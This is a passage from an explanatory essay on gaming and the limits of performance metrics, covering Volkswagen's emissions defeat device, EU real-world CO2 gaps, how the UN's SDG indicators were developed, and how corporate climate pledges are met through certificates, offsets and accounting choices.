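Volkswagen's fraud involved nitrogen oxides and went far beyond permitted flexibilities. In 2013 the ICCT paid researchers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on American roads with portable instruments connected to their exhaust pipes. Diesels had a poor emissions record on European roads, and the ICCT expected those built for the stricter American limits to do better. The BMW mostly did, but the two Volkswagens, which had passed the laboratory test on rollers, emitted roughly 5 to 20 times the legal limit in one case and 15 to 35 times in the other.

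The researchers published their results in 2014, and Californian and federal regulators asked Volkswagen to explain them. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but when California tested the updated cars, they still exceeded the limit. In September 2015, while regulators were refusing to approve its diesels for the following year, Volkswagen admitted to using a *defeat device*, software that recognised laboratory tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and fully ran the emission controls only during those tests. Jacobsen and colleagues put the company's payments at $22 billion, the largest car settlement in American history.

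The affected models dated back to 2009, so the fraud went undetected through about six years of official testing. The EPA did test cars already in use, but it tested them on rollers, and the software could detect that kind of test on a used car as easily as on a new one. Researchers who had no stake in the results and were not looking for fraud found it by measuring emissions on the road, where the software did not detect a test.

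### A new test, and meters on the road

For air pollutants, Europe added a road test with portable instruments and a binding limit. It did not do the same for carbon dioxide, although the ICCT's Peter Mock called for it in CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017). Instead, it introduced a new laboratory cycle, the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure, which resembles real driving more closely. Since 2021, new cars with combustion engines, including plug-in hybrids, have also had to carry a meter that records their fuel use.

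The new test cycle narrowed the gap at first. Díaz and colleagues compared drivers' records for cars registered in 2018 with both sets of official values and found a gap of 30% under the old test and about 8% under the new one. By 2023 the gap in drivers' records had grown to 12%. Onboard meters, which cover nearly 8 million cars registered between 2021 and 2023, show a larger gap of 18% in 2021 and 19% in 2023. This is probably because the drivers' records come mostly from private cars, while company cars, which tend to have bigger gaps, make up around 60% of new registrations. The meter data are also limited, covering only 13% of the 2023 cars. The European Commission's researchers got broadly similar results for conventional cars.

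Changing the test also gave makers a new way to loosen their later limits. The 2025 limits were percentage cuts from each maker's starting figure under the new test, so a higher starting figure would mean a looser limit. The campaign group Transport & Environment calculated in *Ending the cheating and collusion* that inflating the new results by 10 grams per kilometre would cancel more than half of the fuel savings expected by 2025.

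Plug-in hybrids are the largest remaining problem. They can run on a battery or on petrol or diesel, so their official emissions figure depends on an assumption about how far people drive on electricity, called the *utility factor*. This assumption was far too generous, because owners charge less often than officials expected and the engine often runs even in electric mode. Metered emissions exceeded the official figure by 265% for plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 and by 401%, or about five times the official value, for those registered in 2023.

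As a result, the official figures still overstate progress:

| New cars, 2018 to 2023 | Official change | Estimated change on the road |
|---|---|---|
| All cars | −28% | −15% |
| Without zero-emission cars | −16% | −1% |

Most of the real improvement came from battery cars, which emit no carbon dioxide from an exhaust. The limits reward makers for selling these cars, so this is still a forcing effect of a kind. But there is little sign in the figures that the limits made combustion cars cleaner on the road in those years. A gap between official and on-road figures may also be developing for battery cars. The Dutch research institute TNO (2025) found that their energy use on the road was rising, largely because the cars are getting heavier, while the official figure fell slightly.

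The EU tightened the utility factor in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027. T&E (2025) estimated that road emissions from plug-in hybrids would still be 18% above the official figure after the second correction, a gap close to that of ordinary cars. The law requires the Commission to assess by 2026 whether it can use the meters to adjust each maker's results from 2030. Díaz and colleagues think this adjustment could start in 2027. Makers collect most of the meter data and send them to the Commission. National authorities have collected some since 2023, but none of that data had been published by the time of the ICCT's study.

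The corrections may not last. newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2026) reported in June that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections. They matter much more to some companies than to others. With plug-in hybrids included, the average gap for cars registered from 2021 to 2023 was 47% across all makes, 132% for Mercedes and 163% for Volvo.

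## How did the Sustainable Development Goals get their indicators?

In September 2015, the 193 member states of the United Nations adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) for 2030, with 169 more detailed targets. Unlike American car regulators in the 1970s, who had an agreed test and could order a recall when cars failed it, the UN had no agreed way to measure much of what governments had promised. Statisticians took until 2017 to settle a list of indicators, and more than a third of those had no agreed method. By March 2020 every indicator had one. Whether that counts as a success for setting goals early depends on how many indicators gained a method and how many the UN dropped or replaced with something easier to count.

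### The Millennium Development Goals

The UN had already tried global goals on a smaller scale. After a summit in 2000, it drew up eight Millennium Development Goals for developing countries, on issues such as poverty, schooling and disease, with a 2015 deadline. Most of the targets were numerical. One was to cut the maternal death rate by three quarters from its 1990 level.

In *An Immeasurable Crisis?* (PLoS Medicine, 2005), the lawyer and biologist Amir Attaran argued that nobody could measure progress on several of the most important Millennium Development Goal targets, including those on malaria, tuberculosis and maternal deaths, because valid data did not exist. Like deaths from climate hazards, maternal deaths are easy to define but hard to count where governments register few of them, and setting a numerical target did not change that.

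UN agencies chose the indicators for these goals and ran the reporting. In 2013, statisticians reviewing the experience asked for better-defined targets next time.

### Diplomats write the targets

The goals mostly did not get their indicators, according to *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026), a review by the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on SDG Indicators (IAEG-SDGs). The UN set up this committee of national statistical offices in March 2015 to choose the indicators. Many of the people who wrote the review helped build the system it covers, so its praise for the system warrants some skepticism, and its criticisms less.

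Between 2012 and 2015, statisticians sent the negotiators 29 technical notes, matched possible indicators to draft targets and pointed out where data were missing. They did much of this voluntarily or at short notice, and they had no formal role in the decisions. Only about 30% of the targets that governments adopted include a numerical level. Many also combine several aims, so no single indicator could cover them. Once the diplomats had agreed on the targets, the statisticians could not change the wording.

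The expert group had about nine months to find indicators for all 169 targets. It began with a list of 304 candidates, which statistical offices in 70 countries had quickly assessed, and held three public consultations that drew more than 12,000 comments. It soon gave up its hope of having one indicator per target. In March 2016 the UN Statistical Commission, where countries' chief statisticians meet, accepted the first list as "a practical starting point". The General Assembly adopted a revised version in July 2017, nearly two years after it adopted the goals, and made its use voluntary.

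The work was supposed to be technical, but some members of the group had instructions from their governments to oppose indicators on politically sensitive subjects. International agencies also lobbied national ministries to support indicators whose methods the group doubted. By the end of 2016, the group had found 33 targets that its indicators covered only in part and had noted 37 indicators that might fill the gaps.

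### Three tiers

In 2016 the group sorted the indicators into three tiers. It described the tiers in the United Nations' *Report of the Inter-agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal Indicators* (2016) and clarified the thresholds in the 2017 report of the same title.

- *Tier I.* The concept is clear, an agreed international method exists, and countries regularly produce the data. That means at least half of the countries, with at least half of the population, in every region where the indicator is relevant.
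- *Tier II.* The concept is clear and the method exists, but too few countries regularly produce the data.
- *Tier III.* No agreed international method exists yet, though somebody is developing or testing one, or will be.

Countries did not have to supply data for a Tier III indicator until it had a method. This spared poorer statistical offices from inventing figures, and the Tier III label publicly identified the indicators that nobody yet knew how to measure.

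Like the sorting proposed for the adaptation indicators, the tiers help readers judge whether countries can produce an indicator, but not whether it is valid. The table leaves out a few indicators whose parts fall into different tiers. The total number of indicators stayed between 230 and 234 throughout.

| Date | Tier I | Tier II | Tier III |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | 81 | 57 | 88 |
| December 2017 | 93 | 66 | 68 |
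| December 2018 | 101 | 81 | 44 |
| December 2019 | 116 | 92 | 20 |
| December 2020 | 130 | 97 | 0 |
| December 2024 | 161 | 62 | 0 |
| November 2025 | 165 | 61 | 0 |

The 2020 row comes from the United Nations' 2020 report, and the last row comes from its *Joint report of the Inter-agency and Expert Group* (2025). The count was unchanged in the IAEG-SDGs' *Tier Classification for Global SDG Indicators* (2026), dated 30 March 2026. The IAEG-SDGs' review gives slightly different figures for the start of the period (83, 59 and 83), but the overall pattern is the same.

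### How indicators gained a method

Nearly every indicator has a *custodian agency*, an international body that collects the figures from countries, makes them comparable, calculates world totals and helps national offices improve. Custodians of Tier III indicators also had to develop the method, and the expert group asked each of them for a work plan with a timetable. The group published the plans and followed up with agencies whose plans were vague or late. It called the few indicators without a custodian "orphans" and warned that it might remove them in 2020.

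To move an indicator out of Tier III, the custodian agency had to submit draft definitions and explain how it had developed the method, including the countries where it had run pilots, the results, and the part national statistical offices had played. The expert group then accepted the request or sent it back with a list of what was missing. The agency that designed a metric therefore could not approve it, which is more separation than the English hospital ratings had, but the expert group's members worked for governments whose performance the metrics would measure.

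The group moved about 70 indicators from Tier III to Tier II in three years: 21 in 2017, 25 in 2018, counting a few that were only parts of indicators, and 22 and parts of another in 2019. Of the 20 that remained in December 2019, three were close to having a method, and the other 17 had stalled or had no custodian. Roughly four out of five Tier III indicators therefore left the tier because somebody had worked out how to measure them. The UN replaced, revised or deleted the rest.

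This is better evidence for a forcing effect than the adaptation goal has so far provided, and again a deadline seems to have mattered. The group had told agencies that it would review the whole list in 2020, and requests came in steadily before then. In its review, the IAEG-SDGs credits the goals with speeding up international standards that normally take many years, including those for measuring violence against children and deaths in armed conflict. That is the opinion of people who did the work, and nobody can observe how fast the standards would have come without the goals.

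The group also began accepting a much larger share of requests. It accepted 21 of 41 in 2017 and 13 of 14 at its two full meetings in 2019. Agencies may have learned what the group wanted, and those whose requests had failed had two more years to improve them. But by 2019 the group was also writing of the "urgency" of having few Tier III indicators left by March 2020, and that pressure may have made it less strict.

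### Temporary proxies

The goals were set for 2030 and some targets were due by 2020, which left little time to develop indicators. In 2018 the Statistical Commission asked whether existing indicators could serve as proxies while the agencies finished their methods. According to the United Nations' 2018 report, the group looked first at targets due in 2020, targets on finance and other support, and Goals 12 to 14, which cover consumption, climate and the oceans. More than half of the indicators for Goals 12 and 13 were in Tier III at the time, and work on the climate indicators was on hold until that year's climate conference had finished. The group then asked the custodians whether each candidate proxy had an agreed method and available data.

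The IAEG-SDGs published a first list of proxy indicators, mostly to help with Goals 13 and 14, according to its *Global Proxies for Tier III Indicators*. Each proxy was labelled with the unfinished indicator it stood in for, so users could see that the figure was provisional and what would replace it. This was unusual, because officials often adopt a proxy and treat it as the thing itself. The labels should make lock-in less likely, but the arrangement was too short-lived to prove it, since no Tier III indicators remained by March 2020.

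### The last 17

The expert group opened its 2020 review with a three-week public call and received 251 proposals. It would consider only indicators that already had a method and data, and it wanted to keep the total about the same. These rules made sense for overstretched statistical offices, but they also prevented the group from replacing an indicator that had no method with a better idea that also had none.

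The United Nations' 2019 report lists 36 major changes. There were 14 replacements, 8 revisions, 8 additions and 6 deletions. One of the deletions removed only part of an indicator, so at most five of the 17 stalled indicators can have disappeared outright. The list does not give the tier of each indicator, and some changes concerned indicators that already had a method, so the exact split is unclear. Several of the replacements measure something noticeably different:

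| Subject of the target | Original indicator | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| City planning (11.a) | Share of people living in cities that carry out development plans | Number of countries with national urban policies or regional plans that meet certain conditions |
| Helping developing countries towards sustainable consumption and production (12.a) | Amount of support for research and development | Renewable generating capacity per person in developing countries |
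| Climate education (13.3) | Number of countries with climate topics in their school curricula | How far countries have built global citizenship and sustainable development into education |
| Partnerships (17.17) | Money committed to partnerships with business and with civil society | Money committed to partnerships with business for infrastructure |

The indicator in the second row is the weakest, because it would improve if a country built many solar farms but received no money for research. The indicator in the first row used to count people living in cities that acted on their policies, but it now counts countries that have policies. The one in the fourth row no longer includes civil society.

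Other changes in the same review improved the list. Until 2020, the indicators under the climate goal did not include a country's total greenhouse gas emissions. The review added them, although China raised concerns, according to *UN Statistical Commission Adopts 36 Changes to SDG Indicators* (2020) from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a research organisation that reports on UN meetings. Total emissions are among the better-established figures in environmental statistics, so difficulty measuring them does little to explain their earlier absence.

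The group also deleted an indicator on the share of tourism jobs that are in sustainable tourism, and many delegations protested. Suriname's delegate wanted the record to show that some countries did not accept the decision. Stefan Schweinfest, who directed the UN Statistics Division, answered that the changes were a "package deal" and that reopening one would be a "dangerous path". The deletion stood, which was a loss for small countries that depend on tourism, regardless of how well developed the indicator's method was.

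Target 11.c, which is about helping the least developed countries put up sustainable buildings with local materials, lost its only indicator because the indicator had stalled and the group could not find a substitute. The tiers classify indicators, so a target with none does not appear in them, and in the table above the loss looks the same as success. The target later got an indicator again, but in October 2025 it was one of only two in the framework for which the UN's database held no figures. The custodian expected to supply some by that December.

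The next full review, in 2025, accepted no proposals without a method, and the group has dropped Tier III from its definitions. The zero in the table is therefore partly a result of the rules. A new concern that nobody can yet measure can no longer be added to the list and labelled as a gap, as dozens were in 2016.

The 2025 review was otherwise cautious. It allowed changes only in exceptional cases, and the total number of indicators rose from 231 to 234. Work since 2020 has been on data, and it has been slow. IISD's *IAEG-SDGs Updates on 2025 Review of Global Indicator Framework* reports that four indicators moved from Tier II to Tier I in 2024, and four more reached Tier I in 2025. At that rate, moving the remaining 61 to Tier I would take about 15 years, but the goals expire in 2030.

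### One indicator, from enrolment to reading

Target 4.1 is for all girls and boys, by 2030, to complete "free, equitable and quality" primary and secondary schooling that leads to "relevant and effective learning outcomes". The Millennium Development Goals had relied mainly on enrolment to track progress in education. Most governments could report enrolment, but a child can attend school for years without learning to read.

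The SDG indicator, 4.1.1, is the share of children who reach at least a minimum level in reading and mathematics at three stages: (a) in grades 2 and 3, roughly ages seven to nine, (b) at the end of primary school and (c) at the end of lower secondary. This is far closer than enrolment to what parents mean by schooling, but it was much less ready to use. Initially, stage (a) was in Tier III and the other two were in Tier II. Social Watch's *SDG indicators*, a critique from an international network of citizens' groups, called this odd, because the experts had dropped the old, insufficient enrolment figures before they had adequate replacements.

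The custodian, the UNESCO Institute for Statistics, had to define a minimum level that meant the same thing across languages and tests. Montoya and Crouch (2024) report in *On the way forward for SDG indicator 4.1.1a* that the expert group accepted the early-grade stage in 2018. Silvia Montoya directs the institute and Luis Crouch sits on its governing board. The stage was at risk again a year later, when the consultation for the 2020 review included a proposal to shift the indicator away from the early grades. Pritchett, a development economist at Oxford, objected that children who fall behind early in primary school rarely catch up. The wording was kept. The same review added a second indicator for the target, the share of pupils who complete each level of school, which partly replaced what the experts had dropped. Neither indicator shows whether the schooling is free.

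In October 2023 the group moved the early-grade stage down from Tier I to Tier II. Usable results came from two regional testing programmes, one in Latin America and one in French-speaking Africa, and covered only 20% of countries and 16% of the population. The group had just announced that an indicator would need data for at least 40% of countries and of the population to pass the 2025 review. The Global Partnership for Education, which funds schooling in poorer countries, warned in its *Statement on the downgrade of SDG 4.1.1a to a Tier 2 indicator* that the UN planned to eliminate all Tier II indicators in 2025. The warning turned out to be wrong, and 61 Tier II indicators remain, but in the meantime people had to act as if it might be true.

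Many education experts thought the obvious remedy was to count three other kinds of test that already reached large numbers of young children. These were the Early Grade Reading Assessment, which evaluators often used on aid projects; a learning module in UNICEF's household surveys; and tests that citizens' groups ran in people's homes to put pressure on governments.

Montoya and Crouch gave four reasons. Many of the tests measure skills that come before reading with understanding, so they fall below the agreed minimum. Spelling is more regular in some languages than in others, which affects how accurately beginners read, and there was no agreed way to adjust for this. Examiners test children one at a time, and few of the organisers had shown that two examiners would give the same child the same mark. Many samples did not represent the whole country. Crouch had helped to create the first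 of the three tests and had advised on the other two, so these objections were unlikely to be the result of prejudice.

Some critics compared measuring learning to measuring child mortality, for which the UN accepts rough data from many sources. Montoya and Crouch replied that a death is a clear biological event, while learning is a long process that depends on culture. Montoya (2024) answered the argument that the perfect should not be the enemy of the good by saying that a good indicator has to give reliable and comparable information.

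The institute drew up criteria that any test would have to meet, and planned to link each test's scores to the agreed minimum and to check countries' reports. According to Devex's *An SDG indicator on education is safe, but the fight isn’t over*, education experts were "confident" by the summer of 2024 that the indicator would stay, although not all of them liked the plan to save it. The early-grade stage survived the 2025 review. The group promoted other indicators in 2024 and 2025 but not this one, so it remains in Tier II.

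The threat of removal led the institute to write down rules for these tests, some of which had been in use since the mid-2000s. It also created strong pressure to accept weaker evidence. The pressure came from funders and campaigners who cared about early reading and feared losing the only global figure on it, not from governments with bad results to hide. An outsider who looked for gaming only among the parties being measured would have missed it. The institute held out, and as a result there is still little comparable data on how well most seven-year-olds read.

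### Did the available indicators narrow the goals?

The best-known critics of the indicators are the development scholars Sakiko Fukuda-Parr and Desmond McNeill. In *Knowledge and Politics in Setting and Measuring the SDGs* (2019), the introduction to a collection of case studies, they argued that measurement had reshaped the goals. Governments had negotiated an ambitious agenda in public. Each choice of indicator then settled what a goal would mean in practice, though it looked like a technical matter for experts, and the broad aims tended to narrow to what could already be measured.

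Inequality is one of the clearest examples of this narrowing, though here it began in the target rather than the indicator. Goal 10 is to reduce inequality within and among countries, but its first target requires only that the incomes of the poorest 40% grow faster than the national average. Suppose their incomes grow by 3% a year and the average by 2%, while the richest 1% gain 6% and the middle stagnates. The country meets the target even though its richest people pull further away from everyone else. In 2020 the expert group partly filled this important gap in the first list of indicators. It added an indicator of how much taxes and benefits redistribute income, and agreed to publish the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality across all incomes, alongside it.

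The education case fits the critics' account less well. If the experts had chosen only what was available, they would have kept enrolment. Instead, they chose a learning measure that hardly anyone could report, and they also chose more than 80 other Tier III indicators for relevance rather than convenience. The critics' account fits the 2020 replacements much better, because by then the rules admitted only indicators that were ready.

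Defenders of the system reply that the tiers turned vague complaints about poor data into a public list of gaps that governments and donors could pay to close. The claim that the tiers made the gaps public is well supported. Anyone could look up which indicators had no method and who was supposed to supply one, and the outcry over early reading would have been unlikely without a published demotion. It is less clear that the list helped close the gaps. The UN's database grew from 330,000 data points in 2016 to more than 3 million in 2025, but some of that growth may have come from offices reporting more breakdowns of figures they already had.

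According to the IAEG-SDGs' review, one 2015 estimate of the cost of monitoring the goals was $1 billion a year. Another, covering only the Tier I and II indicators in 144 low- and middle-income countries, was $2.8 billion to $3 billion a year until 2023. Countries and agencies expected new funding after 2015, but most of it never came. The cost estimates did not necessarily affect which indicators the group chose.

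That probably explains why methods progressed so much faster than data. A custodian can develop a method with a small team, some pilot countries and a few meetings, but collecting data for 100 countries takes surveys, registers and salaries every year. Almost 70% of the indicators now have good coverage, but for several goals, including those on gender equality, cities, climate and peace, fewer than 30% have at least two data points since 2015, the minimum needed to see a trend. The group also found that data on people with disabilities were especially scarce, although the agenda had promised to leave no one behind.

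### Did the goals change what governments do?

An indicator matters more if somebody acts on it. *Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals*, a 2022 paper by Frank Biermann and an international team, reviewed more than 3,000 studies published between 2016 and April 2021. It examined whether the goals had affected international organisations, national politics, the fit between policies in different fields, the inclusion of poorer people and countries, and the protection of the environment.

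They found that the goals had mostly changed how people talk. Governments, cities and companies described their work in the language of the SDGs, but researchers could rarely trace new laws or budget shifts to the goals. Despite its size, the study is limited because it depends on what other researchers chose to examine, it covers less than half of the 15 years, and the last part of the period it covers coincided with the pandemic. Still, if the goals had moved large sums of money, some of those 3,000 studies should have found evidence of it.

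In another study from the same year, Maya Bogers and colleagues used a more direct measure, the links among the websites of 276 international organisations before and after 2015. The goals were supposed to make these organisations work across subjects, but the network became more fragmented, with organisations clustering around their own issues. Links between websites are a rough proxy for cooperation.

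The IAEG-SDGs' 2026 review is more recent and more positive. It reports that many national statistical offices now coordinate data across government, that regular national reviews have led statisticians and policymakers to talk to each other, and that the goals have been most powerful where countries wrote them into national plans. It offers little evidence that policies changed as a result. Together with the earlier studies, this suggests that the goals have affected statisticians more than finance ministries. The low stakes for governments may also explain why there are few reports of cheating on the scale seen with English ambulance times.

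The review's first recommendation is to set clear, quantifiable targets for future goals and involve statisticians from the beginning. Given the 17 stalled indicators and the missing money, that is good advice. But the review also counts the new standards for counting deaths in war and measuring violence against children as achievements, and a statistician consulted in 2014 would have had to say that the world mostly could not measure those things.

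## How can a company meet a climate pledge without cutting emissions?

Companies that pledged after 2015 to cut greenhouse gas emissions had an advantage over the governments that adopted the Sustainable Development Goals, because common rules for counting emissions already existed. But those rules let companies choose among methods, and several of the permitted methods can lower a company's reported emissions even if its factories, power use and suppliers don't change.

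### What a pledge counts

A corporate emissions pledge is usually a percentage cut from a base year by a certain year, such as 50% below 2019 levels by 2030. A company that pledges *net zero* also promises to balance whatever it still emits in the target year by removing greenhouse gases from the air or paying someone else to do so.

Most large companies count their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of rules that first appeared in 2001. The rules sort emissions into three groups:

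- *Scope 1* covers emissions from things the company owns or controls, such as boilers and delivery vans.
- *Scope 2* covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam, heating and cooling that the company buys.
- *Scope 3* covers everything else, from suppliers' factories to the use and disposal of the company's products, in 15 categories.

A car maker's Scope 1 emissions include those from the gas that heats its paint shop. Its Scope 2 emissions come from generating the electricity that runs its robots, and its Scope 3 emissions include those from making the steel in the cars and from the petrol that drivers burn. Companies' figures overlap by design, since a power station's Scope 1 emissions are its customers' Scope 2 emissions.

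### Pledges first, standards later

The Protocol covers how to count emissions, but not how far to cut them or what a company must do before it can call itself net zero. Companies made pledges anyway. The NewClimate Institute, a German research organisation, dates the wave of net zero and "carbon neutral" pledges to around 2019 and recalls being "quite shocked" by their quality (NewClimate Institute, 2026). By December 2020, 417 of the roughly 2,000 large listed companies followed by the Net Zero Tracker, a research project, had a net zero target; by 2025, 1,245 did. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit and colleagues, 2025) places the surge in pledges between 2018 and 2022 and the first global standards of best practice between 2022 and 2024. The International Organization for Standardization was still writing its own net zero standard in 2026.

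Companies had a metric for their own emissions before they pledged percentage cuts, but they pledged net zero before anyone had settled how much of the total they could cancel by paying others, or what kind of payment was good enough. Many early net-zero pledges were vague as a result. The NewClimate Institute observed that by 2024 more companies had defined net zero as a cut of at least 90% from a base year, but it doubted that their actions matched their pledges.

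### Electricity certificates

Power from wind farms and coal plants mixes in the same wires, so no customer can know which plant its electricity came from. Since 2015, the Protocol has required companies to report Scope 2 emissions in two ways. The *location-based* figure multiplies the electricity a company uses by the average emissions of its local grid. The *market-based* figure depends on what the company has contracted to buy, and the company can lower it with *renewable energy certificates*. A renewable plant receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour (MWh) it generates and can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. The buyer can report zero emissions for one MWh of its own use (University of Edinburgh Business School, 2025).

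A hypothetical factory uses 100,000 MWh a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh. Its emissions are 40,000 tonnes by either method. The company then buys certificates for 80% of its electricity. It counts 80,000 MWh at zero and the other 20,000 MWh at 0.4 tonnes each, for a total of 8,000 tonnes.

| | Before | After buying certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used (MWh) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
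| Location-based emissions (tonnes) | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Market-based emissions (tonnes) | 40,000 | 8,000 |

If the company had pledged to cut its market-based Scope 2 emissions by 80%, it would have kept the pledge without using less electricity. At $2 each, the certificates would cost $160,000, or $5 for each tonne cut from its reported emissions. Halving the factory's power use would almost certainly cost far more and would reduce reported emissions only to 20,000 tonnes.

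Whether buying certificates reduces emissions depends on whether the money leads somebody to build a renewable plant. A wind farm that has been running for ten years will keep generating whether or not anybody buys its certificates, so the sale only changes who may claim the power. Certificate money is most likely to add renewable supply when a company signs a long contract for the output of an unbuilt plant, because the developer can use the contract to get a bank loan. Certificates sold separately, year by year, are much less useful to a lender because their price may collapse. If electricity sells for $40 per MWh and the certificate for $2, the certificate adds 5% to the plant's income, and even that is not guaranteed for next year.

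A company can also claim renewable power generated at a different time and place from its own use. The current rules require only that the renewable plant generate in the same year as the buyer uses power and somewhere in the same wide area, according to Fortune (2026). *The Once in a Generation Chance to Fix Corporate Emissions Reporting*, by the American environmental group NRDC, gives the example of a company that claims Texan solar power for a Pennsylvania factory's use at night, months later. The Protocol's managers have proposed matching generation to use by the hour and on the same grid. This would not test whether the certificate added supply, because a factory next door to an eighty-year-old dam could match every hour of its use without adding any.

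### How much of the reported cut came from certificates

Large companies rely heavily on the market-based figure. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) summarises research by The Conference Board, an American business research group, which found that the median Scope 2 emissions of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, fell between 2021 and 2025 by about 39% measured by location and about 59% measured by market. Much of the improvement would therefore appear without any certificates, because grids became cleaner and firms used power more efficiently. The chip designer NVIDIA and the phone company T-Mobile reported market-based emissions of zero in 2025, although their location-based emissions were substantial.

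In the best-known study of the problem, published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2022, Bjørn, Matthews and colleagues examined 115 companies whose targets the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) had approved. The SBTi is a partnership of non-profit organisations that checks whether corporate targets fit the Paris Agreement. The researchers recalculated the companies' emissions without the cuts claimed from certificates, using the emissions, electricity use and certificate purchases that the companies had reported to CDP, which collects such data.

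Between 2015 and 2019, the companies together reported a 31% cut in Scope 2 emissions. Without certificates, the cut was about 10%, according to Scimex's *Renewable energy certificates might be inflating emissions drops*, so certificates accounted for about two-thirds of the reported progress. A 10% cut was barely consistent with the Paris goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Companies' Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits* reports that if companies continued this way, 42% of their pledged Scope 2 cuts would not reduce actual emissions.

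The calculation assumes that certificates cut no emissions. If some of them helped to build new renewable plants, the real cut was larger than 10%. But University of Edinburgh Business School (2022) noted that earlier research had found buying certificates was unlikely to increase renewable generation, so the true figure is probably much nearer to 10% than to 31%. The sample is also small, and it is unusual because companies that seek outside approval for their targets are presumably keener than most to cut emissions.

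SBTi replied within days in *Addressing the challenges of scope 2 emissions reporting* (2022), pointing out that its approach followed the Protocol's guidance. It argued elsewhere that the accounting rules should be revised for all users. That is a reasonable point about accounting, but SBTi decides what counts towards the targets it approves.

In *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025) later tested stricter rules on 206 companies by excluding certificates that came from too far away, from older plants, or from outside a long-term power purchase agreement. The share of companies behind on their targets in 2022 rose from 28% under the existing rules to 50% with all three restrictions. The combined Scope 2 cut changed much less, from 21% to 17%, probably because stricter rules also raise the emissions figure for the base year, when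 companies were already buying certificates that those rules would exclude.

The companies had more than doubled their purchases since the base year, typically 2019, and the purchases that would fail the stricter rules had also grown. A small group had instead replaced doubtful certificates with sound ones, and would look better under those rules than they do now.

### Carbon offsets

An offset lets a company pay for an emissions reduction elsewhere instead of cutting its own emissions. A project developer, who might protect a forest or hand out efficient stoves, estimates how many tonnes of emissions the project has prevented. After an outside audit, a crediting body such as Verra or the Gold Standard issues one credit per tonne, and the buyer subtracts the credits from its own total. Straub and colleagues found that more than a quarter of companies with net zero targets plan to use carbon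 removals, which can also be bought as credits, but only 4% have set a separate target for them. Without a separate target, readers cannot tell how much of a company's net zero pledge relies on removals rather than emissions cuts.

A carbon credit is sound only if the reduction would not have happened without the credit money, a condition called *additionality*, and if the developer has not overestimated the reduction. Both tests require an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Indicators meant to count only the effects of climate adaptation have the same difficulty, but with credits someone earns money from the estimate. The seller wants many credits and the buyer wants cheap ones, so neither has much reason to object if the estimate inflates the reduction.

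*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, by Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), is the broadest check so far. They searched nearly 65,000 papers for studies that had compared projects with a credible control, such as a similar forest outside the scheme or households without the new stove. They found 14 studies, covering 2,346 projects, and compared each estimate of the real reduction with the number of credits issued. The projects and methods covered had produced 972 million credits, almost a fifth of all those issued worldwide. About 812 million of them, or about 84%, probably represented no real reduction.

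| Project type | Estimated share of credits that were real cuts |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants | 68% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No significant effect found |
| Forest management in the United States | No significant effect found |

A company that emitted 100,000 tonnes and bought 100,000 credits of average quality would report net emissions of zero. By this estimate, its true net emissions would be about 84,000 tonnes.

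Carbon credits can overstate emission cuts for different reasons, depending on the type of project. American forest projects often earned credits for holding more carbon than the average forest in their region, so owners who had felled less than average for decades collected credits without changing what they did. Chinese wind farms earned most of their money by selling electricity, and income from credits was too small and uncertain to determine whether they were built. Electricity certificates sold separately from the power have the same problem. Cookstove developers mostly rely on simple surveys that ask families whether they use the new stove, and people tend to give the answer they think the visitor wants. In a randomised trial in India, 40% of the households that received an efficient stove kept using the old one too, and the researchers found no significant saving of firewood. A method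 that meters fuel or stove use directly carried the lowest risk of issuing too many credits.

These percentages are less certain than they look in the table. Two research teams evaluated 26 of the same deforestation projects, and one concluded that 10.5% of the credits were real while the other concluded that 18.5% were. Probst and colleagues counted results that were not statistically significant as zero, which is an assumption. They also found no suitable studies of waste management or of industrial manufacturing, which accounts for about a quarter of all credits. Many of the credits came from schemes under the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, and governments as well as companies used those schemes. Even so, the average would have to be wrong by a factor of six for the credits to represent the emissions cuts their buyers claimed.

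### Base years and company boundaries

A company can meet part of a climate pledge by choosing a base year with unusually high emissions. Suppose a firm emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2017, 120,000 in 2018 when a plant ran overtime, and 100,000 again in 2019. In 2020 it promises a 30% cut. The target is 70,000 tonnes if measured from 2019 but 84,000 if measured from 2018. With 2018 as the base year, the firm can already report a 17% cut on the day of the announcement, more than half of what it promised.

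Which emissions a target covers matters at least as much. LSE's *Are big companies doing enough to meet climate goals?* (2026) reports, from a review of 2,000 high-emitting firms, that many oil and gas companies leave Scope 3 out of their targets. For an oil company, Scope 3 includes the burning of the oil it sells, so a company that excludes it could run its rigs and refineries on wind power, meet its target and sell more fuel than ever. Across the S&P 500, Tonello found that 82% of companies disclose Scope 3 emissions but only 33% have an explicit target for reducing them.

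A company can also move emissions outside its reporting boundary by selling a dirty plant or hiring a contractor to do its deliveries, though the plant and the lorries go on polluting. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol expects a company to recalculate its base year after a large sale, which removes the advantage of selling, but outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the company has done so. Over four years the drug distributor McKesson reported a 39% fall in its Scope 1 emissions. Tonello attributes the fall to a mix of changes in its buildings, vehicles and lines of business, and says changes in how companies collect and calculate their data are another likely influence.

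### Scope 3 by estimate

A large retailer may have thousands of suppliers, most of which have never measured their emissions, so companies estimate those emissions from averages. In the common *spend method*, a company multiplies what it spends on a category of goods by the typical emissions per dollar for that part of the economy.

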